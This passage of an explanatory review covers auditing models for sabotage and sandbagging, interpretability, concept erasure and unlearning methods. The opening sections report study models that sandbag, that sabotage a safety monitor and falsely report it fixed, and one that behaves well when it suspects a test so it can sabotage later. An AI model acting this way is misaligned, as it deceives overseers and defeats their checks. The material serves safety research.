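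Other blind audits have had very different results. Taylor and colleagues gave a team five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and measurements of internal activity, the team had classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three ordinary models. The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer greatly improved the performance of the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would average.

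In January 2026, by contrast, an auditor at Anthropic took less than two hours to identify correctly which of five models were saboteurs. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had trained three of the models to sabotage the company's work and left the other two as ordinary models. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed. This audit was easier than the others because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they did.

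Even so, an automated auditor working alone caught only one of the three. It held about 2,100 conversations with each model and almost always flagged the incriminating ones, but the evidence did not show up in its averages or overall report. A model that commits sabotage in 0.5% of conversations, for example, would do so about 10 times in 2,100, which hardly changes an average. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

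An investigator can see evidence of a pattern and still misinterpret it. AuditBench is a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. An AI investigator received summaries that described the rising enthusiasm but mistook it for flattery.

The AuditBench investigator succeeded if any of up to ten guesses about a model was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text. On the hardest group of models, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. These models had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and then received the more effective of two kinds of training against confessing.

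One of the successes involved models that gave only positive feedback to users who were researchers at Anthropic. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a tool that made the target model write messages as if it were the user, and many of these invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then ran a paired test, comparing the model's feedback to users from different AI companies. With this tool, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

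### When a model recognises the test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. In one of the conversations that Treutlein and colleagues published, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without permission. Before answering, the saboteur wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test, in which case refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. It then refused, so a tester who saw only the answer would have recorded good behaviour.

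Treutlein and colleagues say their audit doesn't cover saboteurs that recognise tests. Such a saboteur could pass the audit by behaving well whenever it suspected a test, and still cause damage in real use.

Paired contexts can measure the effect of test recognition, as in the Fable 5.2 experiment, but only if the model takes one of the two prompts for real use. If it recognises both as tests, it may behave well both times, and the tester will see no difference. Records of real work can make tests more realistic. To check that their saboteurs had learned the intended behaviour, Treutlein and colleagues took transcripts of real coding sessions and had the model redo a single step. However, the records have to come from work where the harmful behaviour would appear. The saboteurs were hard to tell from the ordinary models on a general set of coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

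Training records have an advantage over tests because a model can't alter them by behaving well while being tested. They are most useful when an engineer already has a bad response to explain.

### Tracing a response to its training examples

Many language models learn from human feedback in two stages. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. If some comparisons are misleading, the reward model may give high scores to bad responses.

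*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the training comparisons that led to a bad response.

1. The trained language model responds to 500 prompts that were not used in its training. A separate scoring model rates the responses, and those below a threshold count as bad. The researchers set the threshold by judging 50 responses themselves. Between 24% and 29% of responses fell below it.
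2. The reward model converts each response, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers called a feature vector, from which it calculates the score. For every training comparison, a program subtracts the vector of the rejected response from the vector of the preferred one.
3. The program ranks the comparisons by how close this difference is to the vector of the bad response. Starting with the closest, it adds comparisons to a set until some weighted average of their differences equals the bad response's vector. If no weighted average of the whole training set could equal it, the program aims for the nearest point that one can reach.

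This step does read one layer of the reward model, but it doesn't examine the language model itself.

In a simplified example, suppose the bad response has the vector (2, 2), the two closest comparisons have the differences (1, 2) and (4, 2), and the reward model calculates a score by adding the two numbers. Two thirds of the first difference plus one third of the second is (2, 2). The comparisons score 3 and 6, and the same weighted average of these scores is 4, which is the score of the bad response. Training the reward model to prefer the chosen responses in these two comparisons therefore also raised the score of the bad response.

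In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted to look professional for an interview at a coffee shop, and the model suggested leggings or jeans with a loose T-shirt. The method traced this partly to a comparison in which someone had asked for comfortable, casual trousers and the preferred response recommended leggings. That advice was reasonable for the person who asked, but the harm came from an abstraction that treated the two requests as more alike than they were.

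Deleting such comparisons and retraining would also lose their good effects and take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues instead changed the reward model's weights so that it became less likely to predict the preferences recorded in the traced comparisons. They then trained the language model to earn high scores from the altered reward model, but only on prompts the language model had answered badly. On the other prompts, they penalized it for moving away from its previous responses.

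The traced comparisons made up only about 2% of the reward model's training data. The researchers tested the method on four combinations of model and task, with two reinforcement learning algorithms for each. They had GPT-4 compare the language models' responses from before and after the method was applied. On the prompts that had drawn bad responses, GPT-4 chose the new response in 73% to 81% of cases. Across all 500 prompts, the figure was 69% to 75%. Liu and colleagues think it may be lower because the method slightly worsened responses that had been satisfactory. The altered models also did better than the originals on new test prompts.

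The researchers take the improvement as evidence that they had found the right comparisons, but the extra training on prompts the language model had answered badly might have helped by itself. A stricter check would be to repeat the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen comparisons and measure how much of the improvement remained.

### When only part of the bad data is known

Tracing and testing will rarely find every example that taught a harmful pattern. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when engineers have identified only some of the bad data. They used two methods to corrupt the training data of image classifiers, which are networks that name the object in a picture.

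In one experiment, researchers added a small white pattern to the bottom right corner of 500 training images, 1% of the total, and gave all 500 the same label. The network learned the harmful heuristic of giving that label to any image with the pattern. The researchers then simulated finding only some of the 500 images by removing those and retraining the network from scratch. Retraining didn't help when they removed fewer than 80% of the 500. The remaining images, which engineers would have mistaken for clean data, taught the network the same heuristic again.

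Retraining without the unwanted examples is the usual standard of success in machine unlearning, and many faster methods try to imitate it. A method that meets this standard can still leave the harmful pattern in place, as can any method that trains on a retain set containing undiscovered bad examples.

Selective Synaptic Dampening did much better with the white pattern. It estimates how strongly each weight affects the network's results on the forget set and on the retain set, then shrinks the weights that are disproportionately important for the forget set. With only 10% of the bad images identified, it restored the network's accuracy on images with the pattern. However, accuracy on other images fell by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another.

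The same method failed completely in the other experiment, in which the researchers swapped the labels of half the images in each of two classes, such as cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found a likely reason in the weights. With the white pattern, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important for the forget set as for the retain set, but with the swapped labels the ratio stayed below 200. The confusion between the two classes seems to have been spread across many weights that the network also needed for other images. Retraining helped more in this case, and the results improved steadily as the researchers identified more of the mislabelled images.

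These experiments also assumed that the known bad examples were a random sample of all the bad examples. That is realistic if engineers carefully inspect a random part of the training data, but less realistic if they find the examples by testing for a pattern they already suspect. If half of the altered images had a white mark and half had a black one, an engineer who looked only for white marks could find every image with one and still have no example of the black mark in the forget set.

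## Can the pattern be found and cut out inside the network?

Tests can show that a Pong agent depends on its opponent's paddle, but not where in the network that pattern is. To cut it out, an engineer has to find the numbers that encode it, check that they cause the behaviour, remove them and measure what else changes. Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeded.

### Four ways to look for a pattern

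Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, called activations, which change with every input while the weights stay the same. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the network represents the concept more strongly the further the activations lie along that direction.

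| Method | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations, each labelled with the concept's presence or value | A weighted sum that predicts the label, and its accuracy |
| Difference of means | Activations from examples with and without a behaviour | One direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large number of unlabelled activations | Thousands of candidate features, each with its own direction |
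| Circuit tracing | A behaviour and inputs that do and don't produce it | A map of the parts and connections that contribute to it |

A probe is a small predictor trained on a finished network's activations. The difference of means is simpler still, because it requires no training:

v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it.

Researchers call this direction a persona vector when it represents a personality trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed such vectors in three steps in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*.

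1. A language model responds to 20 prompts under instructions that bring out a trait, such as malice, and under instructions that bring out its opposite. Each instruction comes in five phrasings.
2. Another language model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discard responses that fall short on either.
3. A program averages one layer's activations over each remaining response, then over each group of responses, and subtracts one group's average from the other's.

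Researchers can then steer the model by adding the vector to its activations while it writes. The developers of OLMo-3-7B published copies of the model saved during training, and usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining (the long initial training on general text). Vectors from early copies still steered the finished assistant, even though later training had made it less malicious and less inclined to flatter. That training apparently suppressed the traits without removing the directions behind them.

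This method fails if the model won't produce the examples. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two models. One, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write "evil" responses, which left one of the two groups of examples empty. But a vector taken from a fine-tuned variant still brought out the trait in the original model, so failing to find a vector doesn't show that the trait is absent.

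A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few features at a time. It might represent one activation as 4 times feature 12 plus 1.5 times feature 907, with thousands of other features at zero. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly to infer what it represents. Because the method needs no labels, it can reveal patterns that nobody suspected. But researchers may misinterpret a feature, and the autoencoder can miss a pattern because it rebuilds activations only approximately.

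Circuit tracing looks for the parts of the network that produce a behaviour, often by activation patching. Researchers replace one part's activity with its activity from a run on a different input, then measure how much the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues used this technique to find the arithmetic neurons. Unlike the other three methods, this kind of circuit tracing tests cause and effect during the search.

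### Why a readable signal need not be a cause

A probe can find a concept that the network never uses. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that in ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.6% correlated. If an agent tracked only the ball, a probe trained on its activations would still predict the opponent's height accurately, because the ball's height is almost the same. An engineer would then wrongly conclude that the agent relies on the opponent's position. Testing the probe on frames where the opponent stands still would reveal the mistake.

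A network can also compute something without using it. To find out whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpreting networks, counts the erasure of a concept as successful if it damages a particular ability and leaves other behaviour alone. For example, erasing the concept "dog" from a network that captions images should spoil its captions only for pictures of dogs. Researchers therefore have to state beforehand which ability the erasure should damage. A successful erasure shows that the network uses the concept, but doesn't show how.

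### A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in which a neural network suggests moves and a search program explores where they lead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies the network mostly without the search. It reads out the preferred move after each of the network's 15 layers by switching off what all later layers would have added. The paper collects 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer prefers the winning move but the full network plays a different one.

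The network might have failed to calculate far enough ahead. Earlier research had found that it represents future moves when it solves a puzzle, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated three tests from that research on the forgotten puzzles.

- **Patching:** They changed a small detail of the position and copied the resulting activations into the original run, one square at a time. The squares where the first and third moves of the winning line end had unusually large effects on the network's preference for the right move.
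- **Ablation:** They cut a single connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same component all at once.
- **Probing:** Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network had solved.

The look-ahead therefore still influenced the probability of the right move, but it didn't decide which move the network played. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues used another chess program's scoring rules and found that the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. They concluded that the network had learned a general preference for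 safe play, which overrode the look-ahead.

To test this, they found the change in activations that would most increase the network's preference for a safety concept, and pushed the activations the other way. They calculated the direction from ordinary games, chose the strength of the push on half of a set of 10,000 puzzles and measured the result on the other half. The best version acted on the second-last layer and reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than random directions produced. With one fixed strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

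This is good evidence that the preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the push did more than undo an override, because it also let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Sandmann and colleagues don't explain exactly how the network implements the preference, and they ran the causal tests on only one network.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first until the last processing step of the final layer, which narrows down where it is lost. Deleting that layer would be a poor remedy, though, because most of what it does is evidently useful. In a tournament between the layers, the moves read out from the second-to-last layer earned a chess rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network.

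A faulty training signal was not the cause either. During training, the network learns to match the results of a search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of the weight. Safe play appears to be a heuristic that works in ordinary games but fails in rare positions, so the aim should be to limit it to the positions where it works.

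### Removing a direction from the activations

Once researchers have a direction that causes the behaviour, they can remove it from the activations with a projection:

h' = h − (h·v)v.

Here h is the original activation and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The term h·v measures how far h extends along v, and to calculate it one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8),

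h·v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6
h' = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08).

The new activation has no component along v, since 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) derives this formula as the smallest change to h that removes that component. An engineer can also build the subtraction into the weights that produce the activations, so that the network no longer produces any component along v.

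Even the smallest change can have side effects. Suppose a later layer uses the first of the two numbers for an unrelated purpose. Its input drops from 3 to 1.44, although nobody meant to alter it. In general, the reading along any other direction u (also of length 1) falls by

(h·v) × (v·u),

which is zero for every input only if u is at right angles to v. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles, but related concepts may well overlap. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers warn that knowledge in AI models is so entangled that the side effects of removing some of it are hard to predict. They list two checks that apply directly here: whether the change also works when the target appears in other forms, and whether unrelated abilities survive.

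Steering in reverse is a cruder alternative that subtracts the same multiple of v from every activation, whether or not the pattern is present. Subtracting 2.6v turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08), just as the projection does. But the projection would leave an activation already at (1.44, −1.08) unchanged, while reverse steering moves it to (−0.12, −3.16), which has a component of −2.6 along v. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents reverse steering as a possible way to suppress unwanted traits that a model picks up in fine-tuning. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the trait can return once the steering stops.

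A direction that produces a behaviour when added won't necessarily remove it when subtracted. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), an early-stage study of language models in strategic games, found that adding and subtracting persona vectors had unequal effects. The models' strategies also didn't always match the way they talked, so evaluations of steered agents need to record their moves as well as their words.

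Zeng and colleagues tested only adding vectors, not subtracting them. All nine traits they chose for AI agents, such as autonomy and resourcefulness, were already strong in both models. Adding the vectors raised these traits by an average of only 2.4 to 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they had little room to rise. A harmful pattern in a trained agent is likely to be strong by default too, and these results don't show whether subtracting a vector would weaken it.

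### What LEACE guarantees

Removing the direction that one probe finds may not be enough, because a new probe can often find the concept along another direction. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), published by Nora Belrose and colleagues in 2023, prevents this for linear probes. It uses activations labelled by whether the concept is present, and adjusts them so that examples with and without the concept have the same average activation.

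A linear probe's output is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so if the two groups have the same average activation, the probe's average output is the same for both. No linear probe can then do better than one that ignores the activations and always gives the same answer, as judged by the standard error measures used to train such probes. Removing each activation's component along the exact difference between the two averages would also make them equal. LEACE takes account of how the activations vary as well, and equalises the averages with the smallest average change of any linear adjustment that does so.

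LEACE's guarantee covers only classifiers that use weighted sums of the activations. Suppose a concept is present when the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and absent when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The later layers of a neural network can compute more than weighted sums, so they could still use the concept.

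The guarantee also holds only for data like that used to calculate the adjustment. In new conditions, the averages may differ again. If an engineer applies LEACE to only one layer, a later layer may recompute the concept from information that the adjustment left in place. The same limits would apply to erasing a concept from a world model, which an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. LEACE also doesn't guarantee any change in behaviour, so the engineer still has to test what the agent does.

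### Subtracting a change in the weights

Task-vector negation works on the weights and doesn't require anyone to identify a direction in the activations. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced it as part of a technique called task arithmetic. An engineer makes a copy of the model and trains it to show more of the bad behaviour. The difference between the two sets of weights is the task vector:

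τ = weights after training on the bad behaviour − original weights.

The engineer then moves the original model the opposite way:

new weights = original weights − λτ,

where the number λ sets the size of the step.

In the earlier network, with weights 3 and 1, the score in situation P should fall to 0 while the scores in Q and R stay the same. Both inputs are 1 in P, so training a copy to give the action a higher score there raises both weights equally, for example to 4 and 2. The task vector is then (1, 1).

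| λ | New weights | Score in P (target 0) | Score in Q (target 2) | Score in R (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

With λ = 2, the engineer gets the same weights as before, which correct P but make R worse. The task vector came only from examples of the bad behaviour, so it contained no information about what to protect. The engineer can use a retain set to choose λ, but λ only sets how far the weights move along a fixed line.

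In this small network, reversing a change in the weights exactly reverses its effect on the scores. That is not generally true of a deep network, where the effect of changing one weight depends on many others. Training a copy to cheat more often could also teach it new ways to cheat, and part of the task vector would then represent habits the original model never had.

### When a pattern is spread over many parts

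Removal is harder when no single part carries the pattern, as with the overlapping arithmetic heuristics and the confused image classes in Goel and colleagues' experiments. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which models quickly relearned a concept after researchers pruned parts responsible for it. The paper suggests that the pruning may have missed some relevant parts, because the exact set is very hard to identify after training. Its method avoids this search by directing unwanted learning into a module built to be deleted.

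Removing several patterns at once is harder, because their directions can interfere with one another. Zeng and colleagues added persona vectors for 19 general traits to Qwen3-8B in all 171 possible pairs. Some pairs produced both traits, but others weakened both by more than 20 points compared with adding each vector alone. This weakening happened only when neither trait was a default of the model. Because the vectors were added at high strength, the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect of removing two, but it does show that testing each change separately isn't enough.

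Sparse autoencoders can be used to act on many features at once. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a method that blocks chosen features during fine-tuning. In one experiment with ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, the researchers blocked either features related to mortality or the same number of features related to artefacts in the data. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, blocking the artefact features improved two scores that reflect how many true cases a model finds and how many of its alarms are correct, while blocking the mortality features made both scores worse.

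The researchers blocked equal numbers of features, so the improvement must have depended on which features they blocked, not just on how many. The model may still have used some of the artefacts despite its better scores, because it could have learned to detect them through the remaining features.

### Removing the opponent from a Pong agent

The Pong heuristic is a useful test of removal because its effect is clear. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. When Blüml and colleagues altered the opponent to stand still, the average score fell from 19 to −15 for DQN agents and from 18 to −15 for PPO agents. IMPALA agents scored lower in the ordinary game but fell only from 9 to 6.

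Delfosse and colleagues built an agent whose reasoning a person can read, called a concept-bottleneck agent. It chooses an action in three stages.

1. An object detector turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position and size. (In the experiments, the researchers supplied this list directly.)
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle.
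3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these properties and relations. The researchers then convert it into a decision tree, which is a series of simple questions such as whether a distance exceeds 15 pixels.

When they followed the tree's decisions in Pong, they saw that the agent was comparing its own height with the opponent's and at least partly ignoring the ball. They suggest that the ball was a less reliable guide because it sometimes flickers on the screen. To confirm that the agent relied on the opponent's position, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score and that of an ordinary deep network both dropped to the level of random play.

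The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with some other concepts they considered unnecessary.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Pong with an invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep network | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| Concept-bottleneck agent with the opponent | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
| Concept-bottleneck agent without the opponent | 17.5 | Able to play |

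Random play earns −20.7 in the ordinary game. The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs, so removing the opponent did not measurably worsen performance in that game. But the agents with and without the opponent were trained separately, so Delfosse and colleagues prevented a new agent from learning the heuristic rather than cutting it out of an agent that already had it. Deleting the opponent from a finished decision tree would leave tests that could no longer be evaluated, with nothing to replace them.

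Removing the opponent as an object also mattered. If they had deleted only the distance between the two paddles and kept both positions, the small neural network could have recovered the distance by subtraction. LEACE has the same weakness, because a later layer can rebuild a concept that was erased from an earlier one.

Giving an agent a readable list of objects isn't enough to prevent the heuristic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) compared agents that received the same game in different forms. All scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong. With the altered opponent, agents that saw only the moving objects, cut out from the background, still scored 20. Agents that saw the normal screen scored about −4, and agents that received the objects as a list of numbers scored −21, the worst possible result. The list made it possible to remove the opponent, but someone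 had to notice the problem first.

A person can review every concept an agent uses in Pong, but a large language model has far too many for anyone to approve one by one. Which concepts should be kept also depends on the task. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but an agent in Ms. Pac-Man needs it to tell dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones.

Delfosse and colleagues also tried leaving the opponent in view and giving the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. They observed that agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent.

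## How do unlearning methods make a behaviour less likely?

In most unlearning methods, an engineer supplies a forget set and usually a retain set, and gradient training determines which weights to change. The engineer doesn't need to find the part of the network that carries the harmful pattern. The methods differ mainly in their loss, the number that training is meant to minimise.

### Gradient ascent

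A language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. In an agent, y may be a single action or a long series of commands. Ordinary training reduces the loss −log p(y | x), which makes the example response more likely. Gradient ascent increases the same loss on the responses in the forget set, which makes them less likely.

Ordinary training slows down as it succeeds, but gradient ascent doesn't. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and has a score s for action A, with

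p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A training step that favours A raises s in proportion to 1 − p(A), so the steps shrink as A becomes certain. A gradient ascent step lowers s by the same amount, so the steps grow as A becomes less likely. When p(A) falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the step grows from 0.1 to 0.999. By then the agent almost never chooses A, but each step is close to its maximum size and changes weights that the agent also needs for other things.

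Models unlearned by gradient ascent end up producing gibberish, a result that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns invented facts about 200 fictitious authors and then has to forget some of those authors. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen them. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to this ideal at the sixth step, and the results then deteriorated rapidly. An engineer could stop early, but the best time to stop varied between cases without any clear pattern.

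### Adding a retain set

Gradient difference adds a second term to protect other behaviour:

loss = average log p(forget-set responses) − λ × average log p(retain-set responses).

Reducing this loss makes the first group of responses less likely and the second group more likely. λ sets how much the second group counts.

In the network with two weights, the extra term helps only a little. The goal is to lower the score in situation P from 4 to 0 while keeping the scores in Q and R at 2 and 3. Gradient ascent on P alone gives the same weights as task-vector negation, 1 and −1, which keep Q at 2 but lower R to 1. If training also penalises squared changes in Q and R, with the balance set so that P still ends at 0, the weights become 1.4 and −1.4. R is then 1.4 instead of 1, but Q rises to 2.8, so the total squared error in Q and R falls only from 4 to 3.2.

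Adding a retain set doesn't stop gradient ascent from going too far, either. On TOFU, gradient ascent with a retain term also peaked early and then collapsed.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), slows down on each example as the model unlearns it. Its measure of progress is the log-ratio

r = log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)],

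where p₀ is the probability under the original model. At the start r = 0, and it becomes negative as the response becomes less likely.

NPO is a cut-down form of direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. That method's loss is

−(1/β) log σ(β r_preferred − β r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where β is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A forget set contains only rejected responses, so NPO drops the preferred one. With a factor of 2 for scaling, its loss is

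−(2/β) log σ(−βr).

The slope of log σ(−βr) with respect to r is −β σ(βr), so multiplying by −2/β gives NPO's loss a slope of 2σ(βr). Gradient ascent's loss is log p(y | x), which differs from r only by a constant, so its slope is always 1. For each example, NPO's gradient therefore points in the same direction as gradient ascent's but is 2σ(βr) times as large.

With β = 0.1, this multiplier is 1 at r = 0 and about 0.24 at r = −20. A log-ratio of −20 means that the response has become nearly 500 million times less likely, but a response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) reaches it if each token becomes only 18% less likely.

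To see how much the brake matters, suppose that every full-strength step lowers r by 1.

| Steps | r with gradient ascent | r with NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO's multiplier at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −10 | −8 | 0.62 |
| 100 | −100 | −29 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −53 | 0.01 |

Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple classifier. Its distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO slows this drift less when β is smaller, and it turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

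When Llama-2-7B-chat was trained to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, only NPO with a retain term passed the test for forgetting and kept most of the model's other abilities. A model passes if it is statistically indistinguishable from one that was not trained on those authors. Increasing the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the retain term preserved the form of an answer while NPO changed its details. The model then answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent but incorrect sentences.

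A fluent wrong answer is acceptable when the aim is to make a model forget an author, but an agent still has to act sensibly. NPO lowers the probability of one response, but its loss doesn't determine which other responses become more likely. With only two actions, making one less likely must make the other more likely, but an agent that can write any command could become more likely to cheat in another way.

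### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations of one layer instead of the response. Before training, the engineer draws a random direction u of length 1 and chooses a length c. The loss is

‖h_forget − c·u‖² + α ‖h_retain − h_original‖²,

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The first term pulls the activations for forget-set text towards the same meaningless point. The second keeps the activations for retain-set text where they were in the original model, and α sets the balance.

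For instance, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target is (6, 8). An activation of (3, 1) has a squared distance of 3² + 7² = 58 from the target, and training reduces this distance. RMU tries to replace the whole activation, whereas projection would remove only one component, so the later layers receive little usable information when the topic comes up.

Barez and colleagues describe two weaknesses of RMU that other researchers found. It can fail when the original activation vector is longer than the random target vector. Much of its effect also seems to come from the network adding noise that disrupts its output when it detects the forbidden topic, rather than from losing the knowledge. That would make RMU closer to suppression than to removal.

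### Why a behaviour is harder to target than a fact

A behaviour such as flattery can appear in a response to almost anything, while a fact such as a country's capital comes up in a limited range of questions. The model has forgotten the fact once the right answer is no longer much more likely than the alternatives. Most of the words in a flattering response, however, are ordinary, so a loss that makes the whole response less likely also makes ordinary language less likely.

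Facts and toxic language may also be represented differently inside the network. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, cite research in which models retrieved facts through a fairly regular sequence of steps, with information about the subject strongest in the early layers. Toxic language seems to be more spread out. The researchers trained probes for toxicity at many layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the toxicity directions clearly differed between most pairs of layers, and that each direction drew on many of its layer's activations.

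They then compared losses on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For hazardous knowledge, they used a variant of RMU that considers only the direction of the activations and adjusts α during training. The same loss reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. A loss designed for toxicity reduced it by 6% to 24%. For each of nine layers, this second loss takes the toxicity direction v and adds up

(h·v)²

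over toxic examples. It reaches zero when the activations have no component along v, which is also what projection achieves. But here the model learns to produce such activations itself, and no one has to subtract anything while it runs. In tests on Llama, changing only one or two layers left toxicity close to its original level.

These results support choosing the loss to suit the target, but the gains were uneven. The researchers' combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplies success at unlearning by retained general ability. For toxicity, it rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on Llama, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 on the other three models. For hazardous knowledge, their method beat RMU on three models, but on Llama it scored 0.00, compared with 0.29 for the unmodified model. The zero almost certainly means that general ability had dropped to the level of guessing.

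### Unlearning a behaviour before it appears

NPO has made a behaviour less likely in at least one controlled experiment. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied cases where training a model to do one thing also makes it do another. They wrote documents about fictitious characters, each with two habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends.

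1. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on the documents. It showed neither of Ducky's habits afterwards.
2. They trained it on 1,000 questions and answers in which it explained science like a rubber duck. It then began to urge users to give up their friends, which those examples never mentioned.

Across three characters, the second habit appeared in 49% to 93% of this model's responses to suitable questions. It never appeared in models that weren't trained on the documents. Training on a similar habit, such as explaining science like a teacher, produced the second habit in at most 10% of responses.

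To prevent this, Hahm and colleagues applied NPO between the two steps. They ran 50 updates with β = 0.1, using a forget set of 1,000 examples of the unwanted habit. After the second step, the models showed the wanted habit in 98% to 100% of responses and the unwanted one in none of 100 responses for each character.

The unwanted habit had a measured rate of zero when the researchers unlearned it, so NPO can act on a tendency that a model doesn't yet show. But they had to know which habit to look for, which is why they call the result a proof of principle. Couplings can also form chains. When one set of documents linked Ducky's style to discouraging friendships and another linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky, training on that style alone made the model recommend whisky in 64% of responses. No document mentioned ducks and whisky together, so someone inspecting the documents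 one at a time would have no reason to put whisky in the forget set.

### Unlearning with a reward

Reinforcement learning can penalise the model's own outputs, whereas the methods described so far train the model on examples that someone supplies. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) introduced one such reinforcement learning method, PURGE.

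1. The model answers questions about the target, such as a famous person. Another language model reads the answers and lists terms connected with the target. After a manual check, the top 50 become the forbidden terms.
2. The model writes a group of answers to each question. An answer earns 1 if it contains no forbidden term and 0 otherwise.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

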